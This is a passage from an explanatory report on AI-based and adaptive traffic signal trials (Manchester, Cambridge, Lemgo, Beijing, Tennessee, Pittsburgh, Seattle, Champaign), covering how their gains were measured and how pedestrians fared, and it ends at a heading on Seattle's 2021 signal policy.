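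It is also unclear from the summaries which algorithm the evaluator tested. They refer to the "Smart Junction" system, and the Cambridge pilot ran at least one Smart Junction algorithm that did not use learning. Nicholson's remarks are about AI, so the evaluator more likely tested the learned agent. But Nicholson also uses "AI" to include the cameras, and the improvement mentioned for pedestrians and cyclists is better detection.

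Even so, the Cambridge result is useful for interpreting the Manchester one, because the gain for motor traffic disappeared in Cambridge, where engineers had just recalibrated MOVA. VivaCity argues in Highways News that SCOOT's performance often declines by up to 30 percent over time because recalibration is manual and expensive. If that is right, and it means journeys take 1.3 times as long as they did when the system was fresh, recalibrating would cut journey times by 0.3/1.3, or 23 percent, the same as the gain at the Salford junction. The match is a coincidence, and 30 percent is the top of a range quoted by a company with a competing product. But the calculation shows that a learned controller could produce a gain of that size simply by replacing a system that nobody had tuned for years.

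VivaCity's supporters can reasonably reply that a city pays engineers to calibrate MOVA and has to pay them again when traffic changes, so a controller that does equally well without this work would be worth having. In Manchester, Watts expected the agent to detect changes in traffic and need no long-term revalidation. The Cambridge trial was too short to show whether a learned controller can keep performing well without such work. Its contract provided for 12 months from the installation of the sensors, with an option for 12 more. A frozen policy can be expected to cope only with changes that resemble conditions in its training.

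The pilot is over; VivaCity's *Cambridgeshire and Peterborough* describes it in the past tense and calls the Smart Junction optimiser "emerging". The company ran another trial at one junction in Peterborough and has offered the system to other councils through an early adopter programme.

### Lemgo

The Lemgo controller, described in the previous section, cut vehicles' travel times by roughly 10 percent. The evidence for that figure is thin but unusually easy to inspect. Müller, who led the project for Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, based it on nine comparisons between the learned policy and the junction's conventional control, each covering one to several hours. Even if each had lasted five hours, the learned policy would have been measured controlling the lights for a total of 45 hours.

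The team chose the periods so that traffic volumes under the two controllers were very similar. This was sensible, because a difference in volume could otherwise explain a difference in results, but it also meant that the developers picked the hours in which their own system was tested. They looked only at medium and heavy traffic. The starvation of side roads described earlier occurs mostly in lighter traffic, so the nine comparisons could easily have missed it.

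The travel times came from cameras at the junction. Müller also checked them against Google's vehicle data and found a reduction there too, but he didn't say how large it was. In his talk, he reported no street results for pedestrians, although their travel time was part of the reward.

The project also reported 15 to 20 percent less noise and pollution, but according to Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, these figures come from simulations rather than roadside measurements.

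The federal transport ministry contributed about 1.2 million euros over 30 months, but the work of upgrading junctions limited the team to one of the ten junctions it had planned. The state road agency let the researchers keep that junction as a test site after August 2022. It is unclear from the published material whether the policy still controls the signals there.

### Beijing

The largest recent claim comes from 千龙网's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026), a June article on the Beijing news site Qianlong. It reports that an AI system now times the signals at 19 junctions in Haidian, a district in the city's north-west. At 13 of them, in the Sidaokou area, average speed rose by about 21 percent and the congestion index fell by about 19 percent. A pilot started in 2025. This is the only case in which a source clearly states that the system was in use in 2026.

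Cameras and other sensors feed data into a three-dimensional model of each junction. A "large model" (the usual Chinese term for a big pretrained neural network) analyses traffic volumes, queues and congestion, and the system generates about 200 candidate timing plans within 50 seconds. When a junction is congested, the system extends the green light by 1 to 15 seconds.

The article does not make clear what the system has learned. A policy like the one used in Lemgo picks an action about once a second and needs a fraction of a second to do it. Producing 200 plans in 50 seconds sounds more like a search for a good plan, similar to SCOOT's approach, with a neural network somewhere in the process. The network might choose the plan, or it might only describe the traffic and leave the choice to an ordinary optimiser, in which case the controller is adaptive but not learned. The article mentions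 neither reinforcement learning nor any training on signal timing.

The figures are also hard to interpret. A 21 percent rise in speed means a 17 percent fall in travel time over the same distance. Congestion indices are often the ratio of actual travel time to travel time on an empty road. If this one is, it should fall by about as much, and the two headline numbers would be the same finding. The article does not define the index, name who measured it or give the dates. The official it quotes promotes industry for the body that runs Haidian's science park.

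The article contrasts the new system with signals whose timing stays the same all day. If the 13 junctions really ran that way, almost any system that responds to traffic should have improved them.

A month later, 千龙网's *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026) called the Sidaokou scheme the city's first use of a large AI model for signal control. It described the gain as a "marked improvement" in the experience of travelling through the area, but gave no figure.

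### Projects that stayed in simulation

Several projects that appear in lists of AI traffic lights have no published street result for a learned signal controller.

A project in Ingolstadt, Bavaria, came close to running a learned controller on public roads. A consortium of the city, universities and companies ran it from October 2020 to June 2024, and promised in its application to test new AI control methods in live operation. KIVI Projektkonsortium's final report, *Künstliche Intelligenz im Verkehrssystem Ingolstadts (KIVI)*, describes a reinforcement learning controller for a whole network of junctions. The policy adjusts what German engineers call T-times, settings in the existing signal programmes that limit when a phase may change. This keeps the safety rules and green waves intact and needs only the detector loops already in the road. The paper *First steps towards real-world traffic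 signal control optimisation by reinforcement learning* came out of the same project.

The consortium calls this the first such controller it knows of designed for real use, which is hard to reconcile with Manchester and Lemgo. Its report describes training in simulation but no run on the street. Other parts of the project did reach the road, including a new bus-priority method at ten sets of signals, which involves no learned signal timing. The pandemic had distorted traffic and delayed deliveries, and the new sensors at three test junctions delivered no data until September 2023, nine months before the project ended. *KI-basierte Verkehrsoptimierung* (Eckel, 2025), a November 2025 talk from another Fraunhofer institute, still described a real-world test as realistically possible soon.

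Toronto's MARLIN is older and better known. It gives each junction its own learning agent, which can coordinate with its neighbours, and in a simulated rush hour at 59 downtown junctions it cut average delay by 27 to 39 percent. *Assessment of Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Hardware in the Loop Simulation* describes a later test, of a kind most projects skip, in which the researchers connected a real signal controller and the small computer that ran MARLIN to a simulation of a junction in Burlington, Ontario. The test included real electronics and real communication delays, but the cars were simulated. El-Tantawy and Abdulhai (2014) listed field testing in Burlington on a project status slide in a presentation, but gave no results, and it is unclear whether the field test took place.

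More recent work in Toronto was also done in simulation. A deep reinforcement learning controller reduced the total time vehicles spent on a model of Sheppard Avenue by up to 19 percent compared with the city's own signal plan, according to USDOT's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026).

### Moreton Bay

In July 2026, the City of Moreton Bay, north of Brisbane, announced a trial at one junction in the suburb of Petrie, with the new signals due to go live later that year. WhichCar reports that the supplier is Swarco, an Austrian company whose system already runs in Denmark, and that the trial will cost $170,000 and end in 2029. The council chose a junction with fairly light traffic and will move on to a more complex one if the trial succeeds. iTnews' *City of Moreton Bay to trial object detection and AI* reports that the council hopes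 to build a business case for the whole city.

The main change is that the new controller treats each movement separately instead of grouping movements into fixed phases, so a left turn, for example, can get a green whenever nothing conflicts with it. The council also plans to shorten the all-red interval when the junction is empty, while keeping what it calls safe margins.

None of this requires learning. City of Moreton Bay's *Green light for Australia-first pilot of AI-powered traffic signalling* (2026) attributes the timing to "both AI and advanced algorithms" without explaining which does what. The cameras and laser sensors that classify road users could be the only trained component. Until the council or Swarco gives more detail, the pilot is best classed as a trial of an adaptive controller labelled as AI.

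### Learned speed limits in Tennessee

A learned traffic controller has built up a long record on a motorway, though none has at a junction. On Interstate 24 near Nashville, overhead signs show speed limits that change with the traffic, mainly to slow drivers down before they reach the back of a queue. Since 8 March 2024, a policy trained by reinforcement learning has set the limits at 67 points along 17 miles of the road. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who built and assessed the system, count about 35 million decisions in the first six months. With a decision every 30 seconds at each point, reaching that total would take about 181 days of running day and night, so the system ran almost without a break.

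All 67 controllers use the same policy. The team trained it in simulation with eight controllers on a seven-mile stretch, then tested it in simulation on the full 17 miles. The team then ran it in shadow mode on live data from the motorway's radar sensors, adjusting the surrounding rules until they were satisfied. A mask prevents the speed limit from dropping by more than 10 mph between one sign and the next downstream. Other safety guards can replace the policy's choice, for example when it strays too far from the actual speed of traffic. The policy's own decisions took effect up to 98 percent of the time, a figure the team had already reported in its first paper, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

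The learned policy was compared with a good baseline, an engineered algorithm that had previously run the same signs. It was 14 percent better at correctly warning drivers of slow traffic ahead, and it responded to unexpected congestion with 75 percent less delay. The team also reports that the crash rate fell 26 percent and that secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash, fell 50 percent. Those two figures are preliminary, compare one year with another, and cover the whole speed limit system, so they do not measure what the learning added. The developers again evaluated their own system, but they released the algorithm and a recording of one morning peak, so others can check how it behaves.

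Speed limits are an easier place to start than traffic lights because drivers mostly ignore a poorly chosen limit, while a poorly chosen signal leaves someone waiting at a red light. In training, the team assumed that only 5 percent of drivers would deliberately obey the speed limit signs. The interstate also has no pedestrians, and the policy needs only speeds and occupancy (how much of the time a vehicle is over the sensor) from roadside radar units.

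### Why so few junctions

The trials that clearly used a learned policy covered about ten junctions: five in Manchester, up to four in Cambridge and one in Lemgo. Counting Peterborough and all 15 sites in Greater Manchester would raise the total to 21, and Beijing could roughly double that. China also has larger programmes, such as Alibaba's City Brain in Hangzhou, which would also count if their signal timing is learned. By comparison, SCATS alone controls tens of thousands of junctions.

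Cost and street works are part of the reason. Most learned controllers need more traffic data than loops can provide, so a trial begins with installing cameras, radar, masts and cables. Greater Manchester had around 200 sensors across its study area. Ingolstadt's three test junctions had laser scanners and thermal cameras on new masts, and the construction work alone cost 711,000 euros. This was research equipment, and a city would buy something cheaper, but the work of upgrading also kept the Lemgo trial small. Ingolstadt's controller uses only existing loops, in an attempt to avoid this expense.

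Another obstacle is that a policy usually works only at the junction it was trained for. According to *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026), practical use still requires controllers that can cope with traffic demand outside their training and that don't need training from scratch for every new network. The Tennessee policy went from eight controllers to 67 without retraining, but it ran on a motorway, where one stretch is much like the next. Junctions can differ in their lanes, signal phases, crossings and bus stops, and each difference changes what the policy observes or what it is allowed to do.

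*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) points out that many studies train and test on the same narrow range of traffic, and that they often compare their results mainly with fixed-time control rather than with the adaptive systems that learned controllers would have to beat. Manchester has more than 750 junctions on SCOOT and more than 250 on MOVA, so an engineer there learns little from a comparison with fixed-time control. Chen's (2022) review of the obstacles to deploying learned signal control also drew on deployments that used no reinforcement learning, which Chen searched for separately.

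The Cambridge result also suggests a commercial reason. Where engineers keep a good adaptive system in tune, learned controllers have so far brought no extra benefit to motor traffic. They have the most to offer where signals are badly out of date, but a city can get much of the same benefit there by recalibrating its existing signals or installing MOVA or SCOOT, whose faults engineers have had forty years to find.

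## How much do adaptive signals improve traffic, and compared with what?

Published results for adaptive controllers with engineered rules range from a one-quarter cut in travel times in Pittsburgh to slower journeys in Champaign, Illinois. The results probably differ partly because the systems replaced different signal timings, as Cambridge's comparison with MOVA suggested for learned control. None of the systems in this section is a learned controller, but a city testing one would face the same measurement problems.

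### One result, two percentages

Suppose drivers lose an average of 100 seconds at the signals along a road whose timing plan nobody has revised for years. An engineer counts the traffic again and retimes the signals, which cuts the delay to 80 seconds. The city then installs adaptive software, which cuts it to 77. The delay is now 23 percent lower than under the old plan, but less than 4 percent lower than under the retimed plan.

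Both percentages are correct. A city that will never pay for retiming may get the 23 percent improvement. But 20 of the 23 seconds saved came from up-to-date timing, which the city could have had without the software. An evaluation that leaves out the comparison with retimed signals attributes all 23 seconds to the software.

The 4 percent figure can also be misleading, because a retimed plan starts to become outdated immediately. At the rate of 3 percent a year that Bell estimated in 1986, the plan's 80 seconds would grow to about 92 in five years. If the software stayed at 77 seconds, the gap would grow from 3 seconds to 15. The software's benefit therefore depends on how often the city would otherwise retime its signals, which evaluations rarely include.

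### Pittsburgh's timed drives

The best-known American figures come from the Surtrac scheduling system. In 2012 its developers at Carnegie Mellon University installed it at nine junctions in East Liberty, a Pittsburgh neighbourhood where redevelopment had changed the traffic and the signals are only 382 feet apart on average. In *SURTRAC*, Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013) describe testing it by driving all 12 of the area's busiest routes in each run while a phone recorded the car's position. They made three runs in each of four periods of the day, plus one in a Friday afternoon rush. They did this under the old timing in March and again under Surtrac in June.

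Travel time fell by 26 percent and waiting time by 41 percent, with each route weighted by its traffic. The team also reported a 34 percent rise in speed, which follows from the shorter travel time.

| Period | Cut in travel time | Cut in waiting time | Routes that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning rush | 30% | 48% | 8 of 12 |
| Midday | 33% | 50% | 11 of 12 |
| Afternoon rush | 23% | 36% | 8 of 12 |
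| Evening | 18% | 28% | 8 of 12 |

Engineers had installed the old timing in early 2011, about a year before the test, and had used standard software to optimise it for the two rush hours. Outside those hours, eight of the junctions ran as actuated signals with no coordination between them, and the ninth repeated a single fixed plan all day. The largest gain came at midday, but because the signals are so close together, an ordinary coordinated plan for midday might have achieved part of it. The rush-hour gains are stronger evidence for Surtrac, because they were measured against coordinated plans only about a year old.

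Each route's figure for a period is based on three drives before and three after, or four of each in the afternoon rush. A driver who just misses a green can easily wait a minute, which adds 20 seconds to an average of three drives. Much of this luck averages out over 12 routes and four periods, so the overall 26 percent is more reliable than any single row of the table. The three-month gap between the two sets of drives could also have affected the results. Traffic was about 5 percent heavier in June, which should have made Surtrac's task harder, but weather, school terms and roadworks also change between March and June.

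The team estimated a 21 percent cut in emissions by calculating fuel use with a standard model, without measuring exhaust. Carnegie Mellon University's *Smart Signals*, which announced the results, called the emissions "projected". A later U.S. Department of Transportation page omitted that word and listed a 20 percent reduction in emissions as something the pilot had achieved.

### From nine junctions to fifty

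*Real-Time Traffic Control for Urban Environments* (Barlow, Smith and colleagues, 2014) reports that the developers soon extended Surtrac to nine more junctions and measured similar gains there. They planned to reach 49 junctions by early 2015. In October 2019 the network had only 50, according to Opdyke's *Surtrac Allows Traffic To Move at the Speed of Technology* (2019).

By then the city had money for a far larger scheme. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) had awarded it $10.8 million for a programme called SmartPGH, which FHWA's *USDOT Announces $10.8 Million Grant for SmartPGH in Pittsburgh* (2016) presents as a set of "Smart Spine" corridors. The target and the date then kept moving:

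- In 2017, the city and the state expected adaptive signals at 126 junctions within three years, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Upgrading to Smart Traffic With CMU Tech*.
- In 2019, the city hoped to add 150 junctions, starting in late 2020. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* describes an upgrade of the existing network to prepare for them.
- In May 2022, Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* still described the work, at nearly 150 junctions on eight corridors, as a plan.
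- In October 2022, Thompson-Graves (2022), in *City of Pittsburgh*, a status talk by an engineer on the project, listed the adaptive system among "upcoming procurements". The first phase was in design.

FHWA's *2025 Program Report* (2026) is the latest official source and gives the status of projects at 31 March 2025. SmartPGH was not among the nine projects in the grant programme that had finished, and its entry still states that Pittsburgh "will deploy" adaptive signals. The entry describes aims rather than progress, so some of the new signals may already be running. But more than eight years after the award, the latest firm count is still the 50 from 2019.

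The known delays were in design and purchasing, so they are not evidence against the software. But because of them, anyone judging the system has had to rely on the developers' own measurements from the first 18 junctions instead of results from a citywide network.

### One week off, one week on in Seattle

Seattle avoided Pittsburgh's three-month gap in a test in spring 2025. In February, the city installed adaptive software at six signals on 15th Avenue NE, beside the University of Washington, and its engineers spent the first few weeks adjusting the settings. They switched the software off at noon on Monday 31 March and on again at noon on Monday 7 April, then compared the two weeks using data from Tuesday to Thursday. The results are in the city's final grant report, *University of Washington Subarea Multimodal Integrated Corridor Mobility for All (MICMA)* (FHWA, 2025).

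Average travel time along the corridor fell from 175 seconds to 156 southbound, or 11 percent, and from 149 to 140 northbound, or 6 percent. Both averages fell in every period of the day, though the northbound one fell by only 1 second in the morning peak. Control delay, the extra travel time a vehicle loses because of a signal, fell from 15.5 seconds to 13.7.

The control delay figure is more informative because it covers every approach to each junction, including side streets. Spread over six signals, the corridor savings average 2.4 seconds per signal, with about 3.3 southbound and 1.5 northbound. The average vehicle at a junction saved 1.8 seconds. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that crossing and turning traffic gained less than traffic going straight through.

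The city also tracked how predictable journeys were, using the planning time index, which divides the travel time that 95 percent of trips stay within by the travel time on an empty road. Over the whole day, the index fell by 16 percent northbound and 19 percent southbound. But it rose by 8 percent northbound in the morning peak and by 9 percent southbound at midday, so drivers at those times had to allow more time for a bad day. As the city points out, a few outliers can easily move this index. This applies to the improvements as well as the increases, because both come from the same three days of data.

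Each method ran for only three days. The city checked that there were no incidents, major events or large differences in weather. It did not measure how much traffic normally varies from week to week, and traffic beside a campus may change during a term. Bus journeys on part of the corridor ranged from 35 seconds faster to 40 seconds slower, depending on direction and time of day. The city attributes this mostly to causes other than the signals, such as how long buses wait at stops. If so, effects unrelated to the signals can be larger over three days than the gain for cars.

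Retiming the signals without adaptive control may also have brought some of the savings. Engineers had just tuned the adaptive software using field observations and a new performance-monitoring system, but the city describes no such tuning of the timing that ran during the week the software was off.

The final report's summary gives a benefit-cost ratio of more than 30 to 1. The detailed figures are 29 to 1 over five years and 37 to 1 over ten. The city used a federal spreadsheet tool to value the corridor savings at $10,079 per weekday, of which 64 percent is travel time, 33 percent is reliability and 3 percent is fuel. Over 250 weekdays a year, the savings come to $2.5 million, compared with an annual cost of $86,000 when calculated over five years or $68,000 over ten. The ten-year ratio assumes that savings measured on three days in April continue for 2,500 weekdays.

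The benefits include only those to people in cars and trucks. The itemised costs cover the network link, controllers, switches and installation crews, but not the central adaptive system the city had already bought, which proved unreliable after it was installed in the area. Replacing that system reduced the planned test from 31 signals to six.

In the example with 100, 80 and 77 seconds, retiming accounted for 20 of the 23 seconds saved. If retiming could have delivered the same share in Seattle, only 3/23 of the benefit would come from the software, and the five-year ratio would drop from 29 to just under 4, which would still be a good investment. The real share in Seattle is unknown because nobody tested a retimed plan.

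### Champaign, where the old plan won

The Illinois Department of Transportation sponsored a tougher comparison. It had SynchroGreen, a commercial adaptive system, installed at six junctions on Neil Street in Champaign, and the University of Illinois evaluated it. The researchers collected their first data in 2013, well before the system was installed. *Evaluation of Adaptive Signal Control Technology* (Benekohal, Jeon and colleagues, 2019) scored each lane group (the lanes on one approach that serve the same movement) separately for each period of the day.

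The first year looked moderately good. Between 2013 and 2015, 41 percent of 83 scores improved and 29 percent got worse. In early 2017, after the vendor had tuned SynchroGreen a second time, the researchers compared it with the coordinated plan it had replaced. The signals ran on the old plan in February and March and on SynchroGreen in April. Under SynchroGreen, 5 percent of 56 scores were better, 32 percent were unchanged and 63 percent were worse. Journeys in the busier direction took 45 seconds longer in the morning peak and 52 seconds longer in the afternoon.

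Traffic on the side road did not benefit from this. On Kirby Avenue, between 40 and 62 percent of afternoon-peak cycles ended with vehicles still queueing, while green time on Neil Street went unused. One of the main reasons cities buy adaptive systems is to move unused green time to busy side roads.

Benekohal and colleagues note that the old plan was already close to the best that conventional coordination could achieve there, so any adaptive system would have had great difficulty beating it. That strong baseline explains why so few scores improved, but not why nearly two-thirds got worse, since software that only matched the old plan would have left most of them unchanged. The researchers found a reasonable explanation for 20 of the 35 declines and none for the other 15.

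The state switched the system off on 5 May 2017, mainly because it was uncertain about maintenance and about how the system would perform if part or all of it failed.

The crash results point the other way. Using records from three years before installation and 18 months after it, the researchers estimated a crash modification factor of 0.67 for multi-vehicle crashes that killed or injured someone at four-way junctions. A factor of 1 means no change, so 0.67 means a third fewer of these crashes than expected. The result is significant at the 85 percent level but not at the usual 95 percent. If the system had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong between 5 and 15 percent of the time. For crashes of all kinds, the factor was close to 1.

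Benekohal and colleagues suggest that slower traffic may have contributed to any safety gain. Southbound vehicles in the afternoon peak averaged 6 mph slower under SynchroGreen than under the old plan. If this suggestion is right, the slowdown that made the system a failure on travel time also prevented some injuries, and measuring delay alone would have missed that benefit.

### What a corridor average leaves out

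Travel time along the main road is easy to collect, but it can improve while delays grow elsewhere. Suppose 1,500 vehicles an hour on the main road save 10 seconds each, while 500 on the side roads lose 20 seconds each. A corridor study would show a saving of 10 seconds per vehicle, but the average over all 2,000 vehicles is 2.5 seconds. With 750 vehicles on the side roads, it would be zero. This calculation also leaves out pedestrians, whose delay Seattle was unable to measure.

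Delay can also move outside the area under study. If the software holds vehicles back at the first signal, traffic inside the area flows well while a queue builds on unmeasured streets outside it. This could have happened at the edges of Pittsburgh's 12 routes or Seattle's six signals, although neither set of results shows that it did.

Over time, faster roads attract more traffic. Suppose new software cuts a trip from 150 seconds to 130. Some people who used to take other streets, travel at other times or ride the bus then start driving on the faster road, and the trip rises to 140 seconds. This is called induced traffic. The added drivers benefit, and the streets they left may be quieter, but a forecast that multiplies the original 20 seconds by ten years of traffic overestimates the time saved.

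Neither test could detect this. The Pittsburgh team made its second set of drives in the month Surtrac began running continuously, too soon for many people to have changed their habits. In Seattle the software had been on for some weeks before the test, and drivers were unlikely to change their routes back during the one week it was off, so any traffic it had attracted was probably there in both weeks.

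### Which results get published

Surtrac's developers also tested the system, published the results and ran it on the city's signals. Iteris' *CMU Surtrac Signal System*, an entry in a regional inventory, records an agreement for Carnegie Mellon to operate it. Smith licensed the technology to start a company, Rapid Flow Technologies, which by 2019 planned to compete for the 150-junction contract. The people who chose the test routes and days therefore had reason to hope for a good result. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and the paper openly reports the routes that got slower.

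Repetition has since made the evidence look broader than it is. In the federal database of transport benefits, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements* summarises the developers' own report. The same percentages appear on another federal page and on the university's site, but all three sources describe the same set of drives.

Insiders produced Pittsburgh's good numbers and outsiders produced Champaign's bad ones, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to who produced the numbers. Smith and colleagues built Surtrac for street grids where several heavy flows compete, and they argue that many other adaptive systems have worked best on roads with one dominant flow. Champaign's Neil Street was a single corridor with different software and a nearly optimal plan.

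Failures often leave no numbers. Seattle's report describes the city's abandoned central system as a change of scope and gives no before-and-after figures. In Ada County, Idaho, the highway district and FHWA agreed to end a $2.25 million grant for better signal timing on five corridors. The district returned the money, and the federal programme report does not give a reason. If ten cities install a system, five cut delay by 20 percent, five see no change, and only the first five publish, the published average is 20 percent when the true average is 10. Champaign's failure is on record largely because the state had commissioned the evaluation before it installed anything.

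Radin, Chajka-Cadin and colleagues (2018) reviewed two decades of federal work on adaptive signals in *Adaptive Signal Control*. They found that more than 176 US cities had adopted adaptive systems since 2009, but that relatively few performance evaluations existed. Early systems had mixed results, while most of those on sale by 2015 had positive results. The reviewers thought the federal programme had probably saved drivers time, but judged the data "too limited to make any definitive conclusions".

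FHWA's 2026 programme report, the newest multi-project review, adds little to the evidence on adaptive signals. It covers 58 grants for advanced transport technology, but none of the congestion findings it presents from completed projects comes from adaptive control of junctions.

### A fair test

Missing data hampered Radin and colleagues, who advise programmes to plan the evaluation while they are still designing the project. For adaptive signals, that means choosing what to compare the software with before it goes live. Engineers should retime the old plan and tune the new system with similar care, then make no further adjustments to either during the trial. If the city can afford a third arm, it should also run the old plan unchanged. The difference between the old and retimed plans measures the effect of retiming, and the difference between the retimed plan and the software measures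 what the software adds.

An evaluator with no stake in the purchase should then randomly choose which days the software runs. For each pair of neighbouring Tuesdays, for instance, a coin toss decides which one gets the software, and staff make the change overnight. The trials in Manchester and Seattle have shown that switching back and forth is practical. Random assignment stops anyone from picking favourable days, and it spreads storms, crashes and football matches fairly between the two methods, so the evaluator doesn't need to discard unusual days.

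How long to run depends on the size of the effect. A common rule of thumb for the number of days needed under each method is:

n = 16 (s/d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of average delay from one day to the next, and d is the smallest difference the test should reliably detect. Suppose s is 5 seconds. A drop from 100 seconds to 77 would be obvious within a few days. Detecting a drop from 80 to 77 takes 16 × (5/3)², or about 45 days under each method, which is 18 weeks of weekdays in total. With only three days of each, as in Seattle, chance would typically shift the difference by about 4 seconds, more than the 3-second gain. Comparing matched weekdays would somewhat reduce the number of days needed.

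The measurements need to cover every approach, the streets just outside the area, and people on foot, on bicycles and in buses. Total person-delay, which counts each vehicle's delay once for every person on board, gives a full bus its proper weight. The evaluator should also publish separate figures for each group and each side road, because the total can improve even when one group is much worse off. Before anyone knows the results, the evaluator should commit to publishing them.

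Alternating days can't measure induced traffic, because drivers form their habits around the mixture of good and bad days. Measuring it requires traffic counts a year or more later, on the roads with the new software and on similar roads that kept the old control. The effect on crashes is even harder to measure. Four and a half years of records from Champaign were not enough to establish whether a one-third fall in crashes was real, so a firm answer would need pooled data from many cities, including those that later switched the software off.

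## Who waits longer when a signal adapts?

When an adaptive signal gives extra green to a busy main road, people trying to cross it are likely to wait longer, whether they are pedestrians, cyclists, bus passengers or drivers from the side streets. Pedestrians in Seattle and Pittsburgh complained soon after adaptive control was introduced. How much longer they waited is unknown, because the evaluations in both cities timed vehicles but not pedestrians. Both cities' controllers used engineered rules, and the evidence on how learned controllers affect pedestrians comes almost entirely from simulation.

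### Counting vehicles and counting people

A controller responds only to the road users its detectors register, and it weights each one as its designers chose. Suppose 30 cars carrying 36 people are approaching on the main road. The side road has a bus carrying 40 people and 4 cars carrying about 5. Another 25 people are waiting at the kerb to cross the main road, which they can do only while the side road has a green light. Holding the main road's green for 10 more seconds saves each car there 10 seconds and makes everyone else wait 10 seconds longer.

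| What the controller counts | Saved on the main road | Lost by everyone else | Better choice by this count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 300 vehicle-seconds | 50 vehicle-seconds | Hold |
| People in vehicles, assuming 1.2 in each | 360 person-seconds | 60 person-seconds | Hold |
| People, including bus passengers but not pedestrians | 360 person-seconds | about 450 person-seconds | Switch |
| Everyone | 360 person-seconds | about 700 person-seconds | Switch |

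A controller that counts vehicles holds the green, which adds a net 340 seconds to the combined waiting time of the people at the junction. The second row shows that counting people doesn't help if the detector can't tell a bus from a car.

In the third row, the controller makes the right choice without detecting any pedestrians, because the bus alone outweighs the main road. But the green that follows may not help the people on foot, because the walk signal doesn't appear if pedestrian recall is off and nobody has pressed the button. If 25 people have to wait another 90-second cycle, they lose 2,250 person-seconds in total, six times what the main road stood to save.

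The length of the walk signal matters too. If people arrive at random and set off only during the walk time, the average wait is:

average wait = (C − W)² / 2C

With a two-minute cycle, pedestrians wait 53 seconds on average if the walk signal lasts 7 seconds, and 27 seconds if it lasts 40. If the controller skips every second walk signal, the 7-second walk comes only every four minutes, and the average wait rises to 113 seconds.

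Short walk times let adaptive software end a green sooner. Once the walk symbol lights up, the controller can't end the green until the clearance time, which is 20 seconds on the 70-foot road described earlier, has nearly run out. A fixed plan sets the end of the green in advance, so the walk symbol can stay on until the clearance has to start. Software that might end the green early shows the walk symbol for only the minimum time, then starts the clearance at once. If the green then continues, pedestrians face a "don't walk" signal while traffic beside them is still moving in their direction.

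### Mercer Street

Mercer Street links Interstate 5 to Uptown and South Lake Union, two dense Seattle neighbourhoods. In spring 2017 the Seattle Department of Transportation (SDOT) put 32 signals on and around the street under the control of SCOOT, an adaptive system the city had not used before. Seattle Transit Blog's *Mercer corridor project shows there are no silver bullets* (2017) puts the cost at $13 million. SDOT's launch announcement, *City of Seattle introduces Mercer Adaptive Signal System To Keep Traffic Moving* (2017), describes a system that detects vehicles in every lane at every junction and aims to minimise overall delay. Pedestrians had push buttons, which register that somebody wants to cross but not how many people are waiting.

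Residents noticed the change straight away, and *Adaptive Signal System Kicks Pedestrians To The Curb* (Ostrow, 2017) collected their complaints for The Urbanist, a Seattle news site that campaigns for walking and public transport. Some walk signals ended so soon that people had to sprint to the far kerb. Others came on, timed out and came on again during a single green for the parallel traffic. This might happen when software runs the minimum walk time and the green then continues. In the worst cases, the walk signal did not appear for two or more cycles, and people waited more than three minutes to cross. Local campaigners posted a video of a signal that gave pedestrians 11 seconds and cars 55.

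Thirty-five people, including SDOT's director and chief traffic engineer, walked the street together on 30 May. At First Avenue North, the signal skipped several cycles while the group waited.

SDOT's *Adapting to Mercer Street* had explained that a walk signal in every cycle, whether or not anyone was there, "would be inefficient and slow down every other mode of transportation", including pedestrians on adjacent streets. The city could detect people waiting to cross only if they pressed the button. It had shortened the walk time to improve overall traffic flow, but anyone who pressed the button would still get the legal minimum. SDOT also argued that people now had more chances to cross Mercer, even if each was shorter.

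That last argument has some merit. With 7 seconds of walk time, cutting a two-minute cycle to 90 seconds reduces the average wait from 53 seconds to 38. But the reduction depends on every cycle including a walk signal, and skipped walk signals were one of the main complaints.

About two months after the launch, SDOT lengthened the walk time at six junctions, from 7 seconds to 15 at Fairview, Westlake and Dexter avenues, and from 7 to 40 at Terry, 6th and Taylor. SDOT's *More Time to Walk along Mercer* reports no negative effect on Mercer travel times over two weeks.

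The change slowed drivers so little because it helped people walking along Mercer, who cross its side streets while Mercer's traffic has a green. SDOT set the new walk times by checking how much green SCOOT was already giving that traffic. For those first two months, people had been kept waiting when they could have crossed without taking any green from through traffic. With a two-minute cycle, lengthening the walk signal from 7 to 40 seconds would halve the average wait. Turning drivers may have lost a little time because they have to give way to people in the crosswalk, but travel times along Mercer would mostly not include that delay.

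People crossing Mercer itself are harder to help, because a longer walk signal for them can mean a longer side-street green, which takes time from Mercer. SDOT did shorten the cycle by 12 seconds throughout Uptown. If the cycle was originally two minutes, the average wait with a 7-second walk would have dropped from 53 seconds to 47. SDOT also told the May walking group that it was willing to stop signals from skipping the walk phase and to measure pedestrian delay in future evaluations, but it made no clear commitment to provide walk signals without a button press. More than a year later, *Eleven Ways Adaptive Signals Frustrate, Discourage, and Endanger People Who Walk* (Ostrow, 2018) still reported that signals skipped the walk phase and that pedestrian delay was not being measured.

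SDOT's early figures, as Ostrow reports them, show eastbound journeys on Mercer 18 seconds shorter in the morning and 2.7 minutes shorter in the evening, while the average westbound journey got longer. One eastbound driver's evening saving would offset an extra minute's wait for almost three pedestrians, but in the morning it would take more than three drivers to offset one pedestrian's extra minute. Total person-delay may therefore have gone down or up, depending on how many people crossed on foot and how much longer they waited, neither of which SDOT's evaluation included.

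The city later claimed much larger savings, of 8.6 minutes for a driver heading to the interstate in the evening peak in June 2019. Lighter traffic could explain part of such a gain. The Urbanist (2018) found that 7,673 vehicles used Mercer in the three-hour evening peak in January 2018, down from nearly 9,000 in SCOOT's first weeks. Critics had predicted that faster journeys would attract more cars. The drop doesn't support that prediction either, although January is a poor month to compare with spring.

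### Seattle's 2021 signal policy

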